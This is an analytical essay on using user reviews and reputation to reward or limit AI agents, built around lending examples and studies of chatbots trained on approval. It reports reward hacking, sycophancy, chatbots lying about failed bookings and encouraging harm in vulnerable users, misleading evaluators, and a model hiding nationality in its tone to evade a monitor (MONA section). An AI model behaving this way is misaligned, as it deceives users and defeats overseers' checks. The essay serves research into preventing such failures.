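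Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its manager is talented. Each project either gains or loses 1. An untalented manager succeeds half the time, while a talented one succeeds with a probability that varies by project and that only he can see. The firm wants him to go ahead whenever that probability is at least 50%. If he is talented and follows this rule, the firm expects him to succeed at 75% of the projects he chooses. A success therefore raises its estimate of the chance that he is talented to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. A borderline project is equally likely to succeed or fail, so taking it on would lower the estimate to 47% on average. Doing nothing keeps the estimate at 50%, so he passes the project up. The firm then expects even better results from the projects he does choose, which makes the next weakest ones unattractive to him, and eventually he proposes none.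 Holmstrom adds that the problem may be less severe in practice, for instance if a manager who knows he is undervalued takes risks to prove himself.

A scoring agent could avoid being tested on difficult applications by referring them to a loan officer. In a hypothetical example, the agent gets 98% of 900 easy cases right and 70% of 100 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 95.2%. If it refers every hard case, its score rises to 98%. But if the officer gets only 60% of those cases right, the bank's accuracy drops to 94.2%. Banks often want hard cases referred, so a rule against it would be a mistake. The bank could instead partly penalize the agent for referred cases that go wrong, or compare its results only on cases of similar difficulty.

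The agent may also be able to influence who judges it. If one officer scores its work 0.9 on average and another scores the same work 0.7, the agent can raise its average score from 0.8 to 0.85 by sending the first officer three-quarters of its cases instead of half. Assigning reviewers at random would prevent this.

### Changing what reviewers want

Random assignment does not help if the agent changes what the reviewers value. In the original lending example, the strict policy had an average rating of 0.733 and the pleasing policy 0.667. Suppose after a year of instant approvals, both lenders have reorganised their work around speed and rate the pleasing policy 1. The agency still rates it 0.3, so the policy's average rises to 0.767.

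Compared with staying strict, an agent that switches to the pleasing policy loses 0.067 a month for 12 months and gains 0.033 a month after that. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the discounted losses total 0.48 and the gains 0.09, so the agent stays strict. With γ at 0.99, the losses total 0.76 and the gains 2.95, so it switches.

A high discount factor makes betrayal less attractive, but it increases the agent's incentive to reshape the reviewers and to do unnecessary work, such as the mechanic's tune-up. A designer therefore can't solve all of these problems by making the agent more far-sighted.

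It is hard to say which changes in the reviewers are illegitimate. Lenders might come to value speed because they found that it helped their customers, or only because the agent had accustomed them to it, and the ratings would look the same in both cases.

### When an imperfect score is safe

A score may not be good enough even if it ranks the available policies correctly. The following invented figures show why.

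| Policy | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Careful | 1 | 1 |

The score puts the three policies in the right order. But an agent can also mix policies, for example by being careful in 70% of cases and careless in the rest. This mixture's true value and score are both 0.7. If the agent then switches to the moderate policy, its score rises to 0.8 while its true value drops to 0.5.

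In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, a higher score is guaranteed never to come with a lower true value only if the score ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, or if either the score or the true value is the same for every policy. Almost no set of reviews could meet that standard. The guarantee is easier to achieve when the agent can choose only from a short list, such as the three unmixed policies in the table.

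The theorem shows that a loss is possible, but not how large or likely it is. In the table, an agent that reached the highest score would also have the highest true value. How much a designer should worry depends on the size of the errors and how strongly training selects for them. Suppose a designer tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the policy's true value plus an independent error. If true values and errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of the winner's lead is error. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, nearly all of the lead can be error.

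### Chen's reply on reward hacking

Chen treats reward hacking as a problem for all AI researchers, and argues that a proposal deserves serious consideration even if it isn't "entirely foolproof". This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject his proposed reward simply because an agent might exploit it. That standard would also stop a bank from rewarding an agent for avoiding defaults, because the agent could avoid them all by refusing every loan applicant.

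Both rewards can fail, but reviews seem to add problems that a count of defaults lacks, which matters to a bank choosing between them. An agent can hide or postpone defaults, and it might tamper with the records. When the reward comes from reviews, an agent can charm the reviewers, persuade them to want something else, or mislead them, as the chatbots trained on immediate ratings misled shoppers.

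Reviewers also draw conclusions about what kind of agent they are judging. The motorists and Morris's decision maker penalise correct decisions because they reason well about which other kinds of agent would have made them. A count of defaults involves no such reasoning, so an agent trained on it has no incentive to approve a bad applicant just to look fair-minded.

But reviewers can notice what the designers forgot to measure. If an agent started refusing every applicant, its default count would be low, but a loan officer could notice the problem and lower her rating. Reviews are therefore most useful where a fixed measure leaves out something people can easily see. The danger is greatest when the agent has a lot of influence over what reviewers see and want.

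Chen's main argument for esteem was that an agent can reliably keep esteem only if it is also motivated to be trustworthy. The mechanic has that motive from the start, since he wants exactly what his customers want. But he will lose his business if he ignores his reputation and five cars in a row have worn-out engines. To protect his reputation, he'll give a tune-up to a car that needs a new engine.

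## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval

Chatbot companies have included users' reactions in the reward, which is the closest anyone has come to trying Chen's idea on real trustors at scale. Their signals are much simpler than his. Each user normally reacts only to their own conversation, every user's reaction counts equally, and outsiders rarely see the exchange.

### What a heart measures

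*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Meta, whose chatbot lets users leave a heart on a reply by pressing and holding it. Users do this for about one reply in a thousand. Meta preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings because hearts were more closely linked to users coming back. New users whose first-day "heart emoji ratio" was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. The link may only mean that people who like the chatbot both leave hearts and return.

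Hearts are too rare to train on directly, so Meta built a reward model to predict them. Meta trained it on a million replies, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up a tenth of the total. Replies without hearts counted as negative examples, whether the user had hated them, liked them without reacting, or closed the app.

The model predicted hearts well. Given one reply that had earned a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

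But the reward model mostly predicted tone. Users left hearts on encouraging messages, farewells, and factual answers they thought were correct, yet the model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave hearts on refusals. Filtering out such cases helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to correct for them.

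### More hearts and less help

Meta then trained three versions of a chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on the judgments of expert annotators, who resemble Chen's third parties because they judge the chatbot without relying on it. The experiment therefore combined feedback from trustors and third parties, although Meta set each reward's weight itself, without regard to anyone's standing.

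Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (helpfulness, safety, hearts) | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
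| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% increase in hearts is fairly reliable. The moderate version's increase, measured at 9.7%, could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent when one user may send dozens.

The loss of helpfulness is hard to judge from the raw scores. If the scores can be read in the usual way for a model trained on comparisons, the gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original version's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues report up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that earned 28% more hearts also lost the most helpfulness.

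Some of this loss may have come simply from giving helpfulness a smaller share of the total weight. The aggressive version's weights add up to 1.3, so helpfulness made up 54% of the total instead of 70%. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally went together with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. A fourth version, with the same extra weight on some harmless goal, would have shown how much helpfulness falls when any objective is added.

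The farewells are a clearer case of reward hacking. People tend to leave a heart when they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant conversation. The aggressive version answered a user who typed gibberish with one cheerful farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In lending, a comparable question would be a request for a missing bank statement.

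Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. This increase does not establish that users were better off. The link between hearts and returning users may not hold for a chatbot trained to collect hearts, and Han and colleagues leave training directly on retention or trust to future work.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

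The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the chatbot's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. OpenAI believed that the combination had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

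That explanation is plausible but untested, since OpenAI's account doesn't compare the model with a version trained without the ratings. Ratings were also not entirely new to its training. Earlier the same week, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had described them as part of how it normally taught its models, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Meta's experiment is better evidence about causes, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

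The OpenAI case also shows how a company's checks can fail. Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, let a small number of users try it, and had experienced staff talk to it. The test results were generally good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some of the staff thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

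The trial was not an independent check, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs ratings, which were also part of the reward. If users reward flattery, a model trained to flatter them will do well on both the reward and the trial. The staff were closer to the third parties Chen had in mind, because they knew what the chatbot was supposed to do and did not depend on its answers. But they had only an impression, and the numbers were favourable.

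In spring 2025, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials went well. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, and was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the chatbot's default behaviour, which could give people outside the conversation a say, as Chen wanted. The company may have changed how it uses ratings since then.

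### Whether people trust a chatbot that takes their side

A heart or a thumbs-up is at best a rough measure of how highly a user regards a chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked people directly how much they trusted one. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum, where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the community. In another, 800 participants talked for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed either to defend the participant's conduct or to condemn it.

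The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were when the chatbot took their side.

| Question | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

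The questions about morals included whether the chatbot was truthful and had integrity and goodwill. Believing that someone has these qualities is close to what Pettit means by thinking well of them. This makes the result worse for Chen than a finding about ratings alone. If people only exaggerated in their reviews, a better or private review form might help, but here someone who reported her esteem honestly would still favour the chatbot that took her side. Participants were also about as likely to describe the flattering version as objective as the critical one.

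However, the instructions in the live experiment told the critical version to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while the other version took the participant's side. Some of the gap between them may therefore reflect a dislike of harshness. The conflicts were ambiguous, so some participants who got the critical version had probably done nothing wrong. A tactful chatbot that disagreed only when it had good grounds might have earned as much trust as the supportive version, but the experiments did not test this.

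The other people in these quarrels gave no ratings, just as refused applicants are missing from Chen's list of reviewers. If a participant decided not to apologise, her sister or flatmate bore some of the harm, and the chatbot's score went up.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 existing models between March and August 2025 on 2,000 forum posts whose writers the community had blamed. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The researchers did not train a chatbot on the ratings they collected, and it is impossible to tell from their test how much of any model's flattery came from training on user ratings.

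In March 2026, *Science* published a later version of the study (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026), with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The experiments confirmed that even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

### Playing to an audience

Chen wanted a panel of reviewers, whereas Meta and OpenAI collected one user's reaction to each reply. El and Zou (2025) came closer to a panel in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and had 20 simulated people judge every message, weighting their judgments equally.

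For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Another language model simulated 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose between the messages. The first model learned to imitate the majority's choice. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the simulated people's comments on both messages. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. A separate language model compared the messages with the source material and counted the misleading ones.

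With the second version of the training, the results were:

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
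| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, the trained model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. But Llama's social media posts became more popular with the audience while containing less disinformation, so winning approval did not always require misleading people.

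The link between approval and deception is weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. They pair a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. Their headline figures for elections combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

In the simpler version of the training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, even though the audience preferred the trained model only 50.1% of the time. With such a slight preference, it is hard to blame the extra deception on a search for approval. Perhaps any further training on its own pitches would have made the model more careless. El and Zou could have checked this by training another copy on pitches picked at random.

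The researchers also tested whether real people share the simulated audience's taste. When shown two descriptions of the same product, people chose the one by the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. They saw only the descriptions, so they couldn't check the claims against the product itself.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

A chatbot can look good on average while treating a small group of users badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some wanted emotional support, some were booking travel, and others asked for advice about a risky decision or a political question.

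Training quickly undid much of the good behaviour that developers had trained into the original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the errors and disliked hearing about them. This is the same strategy as hiding error messages in Lang and colleagues' example. The chatbot also learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

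Williams and colleagues had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it isn't surprising that the chatbot learned it. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the users in the emotional-support setting were susceptible. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect did not depend much on the exact cue, and it persisted even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

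Chen's weights would probably not prevent this. For example, a user with a drinking problem might rate encouragement to keep drinking 1.0 and honest advice 0.2 (invented figures). If her ratings count for a tenth as much as other people's, the rewards shrink to 0.1 and 0.02, but encouragement still gets the larger one. Nobody else rates her conversation, so a lower weight may slow the chatbot's learning without changing what it learns, unless some other reward counteracts hers.

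A second reviewer who read the same conversation could change what the chatbot learns. If this reviewer rated the encouragement 0 and the honest advice 0.9, the honest advice would get a higher reward as long as the reviewer had at least 47% of the weight. The number of third parties matters less here than whether one of them reads the conversations that go wrong. But people would understandably object to strangers reading what they told a chatbot when they were distressed.

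Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm but did not reliably stop it. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter was worse at recognising this as harmful. They also mixed in ordinary safety training data, which had little effect on the harmful behaviour even when it made up to 75% of the total.

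Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reliably catch the problem either. Even when every user rewarded bad behaviour, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of users did, the chatbots' scores showed no difference. Random checks of conversations would need to be large, because at that rate a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including no susceptible user.

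The chatbot's explanations were also unreliable. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. To anyone checking, this reasoning would have looked very much like the trustworthy motive that Chen hoped for.

The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers deliberately gave the chatbot clues about who was susceptible. Real conversations may contain weaker clues, although people who talk to the same chatbot every day reveal a lot about themselves. The researchers found similar harm in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small by later standards.

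### Reviewers who can't check the answer

A company could avoid some of these problems by asking reviewers whether an answer is correct instead of whether they like it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on such judgments makes models more accurate or only more convincing. Their evaluators' only stake in the answers was a higher payment for judging them correctly, so they resemble Chen's third parties more than his trustors.

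In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to judge the answer. In another, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers trained the question-answering model with a reward model built from either judgments of similar arguments or people's general preferences about chatbot responses. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked programs.

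| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but could pass every test the students thought of, even when it was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on these programs, 558 seconds each instead of 540, but still made more mistakes.

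These results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. Although their paper had not mentioned it, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often have to work without the full facts.

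Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment based on general preferences. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it did little better than guessing after training, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the full story. Even with the cut stories, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which suggests that the original failure also depended on the model or how it was prompted.

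They repaired only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also do not dispute that training on people's feedback can reward models for misleading those people. Carroll also co-led the study of susceptible users.

The repaired experiment is encouraging for Chen, because training with a reward model built from ordinary people's preferences did make a model right more often once both models had the facts. A bank can't always supply the facts. A loan officer who rates a refusal can judge only whether the reasons sound convincing, much like the reward model without the story.

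## Using reviews to limit an agent instead of rewarding it

A bank can collect ratings of a lending agent without training the agent on them. It could use the ratings to decide how large a loan the agent may approve alone, or whether to release a new version, and train the agent on something else, such as repayments. This removes the direct incentive to please reviewers, although some indirect incentive can remain.

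### Reputation as permission

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, proposes rules for how people and AI agents could hand tasks to one another. It defines *reputation* as an agent's public, verifiable history, and *trust* as a private threshold that each delegator sets for a particular task. Two lenders can therefore read the same record and act differently. If the scoring agent's reputation is 0.85, L1 might let it approve car loans alone, while L2 might require 0.95 for mortgages and have an officer check every one. Because each lender sets its own permissions, they don't require a single number that trades L1's wishes against L2's, as Chen's reward does.

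In this framework, an agent's authority grows with its score. Agents with low scores face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of each transaction, while agents with high scores work with little intervention. If an agent's score drops suddenly, the system withdraws its permissions.

A bank could apply this with loan ceilings (invented figures):

| Reputation score | Largest loan the agent may approve alone |
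|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | none |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | $5,000 |
| Above 0.95 | $50,000 |

Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, an agent with no bad reviews reaches the first ceiling after three good reviews and the second after 19, even if all 19 were for loans of $200. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can inflate their reputations in this way, by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They discuss three kinds of record:

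- A tamper-proof ledger lists the outcome of every task. Easy tasks can inflate it.
- Signed credentials state that a known party vouches for the agent at one kind of work. A credential for $200 loans would count for nothing with mortgages.
- Behavioural scores measure how the agent works, for instance how clearly it explains its reasoning. These seem the easiest to earn with polish, given that the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment wrote plausible justifications for harmful advice.

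*AgentReputation* (2026) likewise proposes separate reputation cards for separate contexts. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) gives each of an agent's skills one of four permission levels: only drafting actions, acting once a human approves, acting with spot checks, or acting freely subject to a later audit. A lending agent might be free to ask for missing documents but need a human's approval for every refusal, since wrongful refusals leave no trace. Agents cannot change their own levels, but the paper leaves open how results should change them.

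A ceiling on each loan does not limit the total amount an agent can lend. An agent could approve 1,000 bad loans of $5,000 before the first borrower defaults, putting $5 million at risk. If the bank also caps the agent's unpaid loans at $500,000, a misleading score can put no more than that at risk at any one time. This limit on losses is the main advantage of permissions over rewards, because a misleading reward changes how the agent makes all its later decisions.

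The cap has to apply to the company behind the agent. Otherwise, the company could enter ten agents under different names and put $5 million at risk again. *AgentValve* (2026) builds a similar protection into payments between agents. An attacker's fake identities cannot increase the capacity that honest agents extend to the attacker's group, no matter how many the attacker creates.

### How the pressure returns

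An agent that plans ahead may still try to raise its review score. Suppose its training reward is 1 a month under the lower ceiling and 3 under the higher one, because it earns more from larger loans. Flattering the reviewers for a month reduces its reward by 5 but secures the higher ceiling permanently. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the higher ceiling adds 2 × 0.9/0.1, or 18, to its discounted future reward, so the agent gains more from flattery than it loses. The bank can avoid this by training the agent on each loan separately and rewarding sound decisions equally, regardless of loan size.

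Some designs deliberately tie an agent's earnings to its reputation. Tomašev and colleagues want reputation to be a valuable asset, so that agents behave well to protect their future earnings. In *AgentCity* (2026), reputation determines who may take part and adjusts what they earn, but earnings cannot raise reputation. Both designs restore part of Chen's incentive, which is weak when agents can change their names. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines that weakness in markets where an honest agent can expect future income but has to spend effort to earn it.

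The agent's developers can also anticipate reviews and shape the agent to get good ones. If a company tries ten versions and sells the one with the best reviews, it selects for whatever reviewers like. This selection is weaker than training, which may adjust an agent thousands of times, but it does not depend on how the agent learns.

### Reputation registries in use

Public registries of AI agents' reputations already exist. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single operator controls. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the registries up to 13 May, when they held about 173,000 agents and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Only 3–15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service.

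| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

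The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. Unrelated customers of the same currency exchange might also have a common source, so the true shares could be lower. In the largest groups, though, reviewers also reused the same scores and templates across many agents. Among agents that still had other feedback, removing the flagged reviews lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

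The registries' built-in summary is a plain average of ratings, which can be almost any size. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

A lender that tied its loan ceilings to plain averages of ERC-8004 feedback would let strangers raise those ceilings for a few cents. The specification warns against averaging everyone's feedback and leaves the scoring to other services. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by relying on the averages, but they recommend accepting only feedback that refers to a real payment or task, using a median or trimmed mean, and limiting each reviewer's influence. A bank that knows its reviewers could do all of this more easily than an open registry.

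### Reviews as a check before release

Developers could also use reviews to veto new versions. They would train a version without using reviews as a reward, let reviewers try it, and cancel the release if its ratings were lower than the current version's. Higher ratings would bring no reward, so the developers would have no reason to make the agent more likeable.

Such a check tends to keep whatever version is already running in place. In the original example, the two lenders' ratings average 0.85 for the pleasing policy and 0.65 for the strict one. If the bank consults only the lenders and already uses the pleasing policy, the check blocks the strict one. Adding a veto for the public agency, G, doesn't help, because the lenders still object. A fixed minimum works better here. If every reviewer must give at least 0.5, the strict policy passes with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the pleasing policy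 fails because G gives it 0.3.

The check also misses faults that reviewers enjoy. It would probably have passed OpenAI's flattering update, which the trial users seemed to like. At least one reviewer needs to see what the others can't and have the authority to stop the release.

Repeated attempts weaken the check further. Suppose a worse version has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit ten such versions, each to a new group of reviewers, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. The bank could limit the number of attempts or retest any version that passes.

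### Approving a step before its result

Reviewers' approval can also stay in the training reward under tighter rules. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It works as follows:

1. The agent chooses a step, such as asking for a bank statement.
2. An overseer rates how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out.
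3. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that step using only the step's immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't count, as if γ were zero.

An agent can still learn a long plan this way, but only if the overseer approves of each step. The agent has no incentive to prepare a trick now that will bring it reward later. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this in a formal model, where the agent has an incentive to influence its present situation and rewards but not later ones.

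This would help with some of the problems from the economic models. The honest mechanic would have no reason to do an unnecessary tune-up, because it loses him 2 today and the customers it would win him tomorrow no longer count. An agent also wouldn't accept a year of lower ratings to change what lenders want. But the threat of losing a good reputation would no longer deter betrayal, so the overseer would have to recognise a betrayal from the step itself.

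In one of the paper's three tests, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time, so the model could get a higher reward by cheating and using nationality.

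With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. With MONA, the rewriting step earned no credit for the later decision, and the model did not learn to pass on the nationality. Its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

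In the second test, a model wrote its own tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, judged by tests it had not written. In the third test, an agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and one trained with MONA never did.

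Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tests to reward cheating, so the results don't show how often agents would cheat in ordinary work. In the grid, the overseer's approval also came from an exact calculation of how useful each step was. Heath replaced this calculation with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour, which is closer to what a bank would have. His best agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat.

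### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. An agent still gains by making the overseer believe that a step will turn out well.

Letting the overseer see results can undo MONA's benefit. In a variation on the loan test, the approval for each rewritten application depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading it, and the model learned to convey the nationality to the copy through its tone. This result conflicts with the approach of Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbot gave better advice when evaluators saw the consequences before judging it. Showing reviewers the consequences seems better when an agent decides a loan in one step. When the agent also writes a summary that a later decision depends on, showing them the consequences risks the problem MONA is meant to prevent.

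The method also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a famous move in the board game Go, made by the program AlphaGo, that top players at first mistook for a blunder. A lending agent trained with MONA would likewise fail to learn a sound but surprising way to identify good borrowers. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using the method on the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

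### Auditing scores against outcomes

A bank could leave reviewers out of the agent's training and use audits to check whether their scores are still informative. Ghasemi and Crowley's audits changed the reviewers' weights while the agent was learning, but the bank's audit results would go only to its managers.

The audit needs to cover refusals as well as defaults, which means approving some randomly chosen applicants whom the agent would have refused. If the bank approves 400 of them and 15% default, it learns the default rate among refused applicants to within about 3.5 percentage points.

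The bank could then compare the agent's reviews with the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. If the agent's average rating rose from 0.80 to 0.90 in a year while that share rose from 60% to 85%, the rating would no longer be a good guide to the agent's refusals. The bank could retrain the agent or lower its loan ceiling.

Farquhar and colleagues give a reason to keep auditors out of training: an agent trained against a monitor may learn to evade it, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. But their loan experiment is weak evidence for this. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. Still, an agent that has never trained on an auditor's findings has had no chance to learn what that auditor misses.

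The developers may learn them instead if they keep choosing versions that do well in audits. That is mostly desirable when the audit counts defaults and wrongful refusals, but if the audit includes the auditors' impressions, it rewards pleasing the auditors.

Audits of loans also take years, but Tomašev and colleagues propose correcting an agent's reputation whenever someone discovers an old error, even after the deadline for disputes. A late default could then still lower the agent's loan ceiling. ERC-8004 includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no such registry operating on the three blockchains.

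### How much of Pettit's argument survives

| Use of reviews | Does the agent learn from them? | Can it gain by pleasing reviewers? | What remains of Pettit's mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteem-sensitive reward | yes | yes, directly | reward stands in for the desire for esteem |
| Permission | not directly | yes, if later rewards depend on its permissions | the lender shows trust by risking money |
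| Release check | no | only if developers select for it | developers may fear a public failure |
| Approval of steps (MONA) | yes | yes, within one step | approval of each act, but no lasting good name |
| Outcome audit | no | hardly, if the audit counts only outcomes | developers may want a good record |

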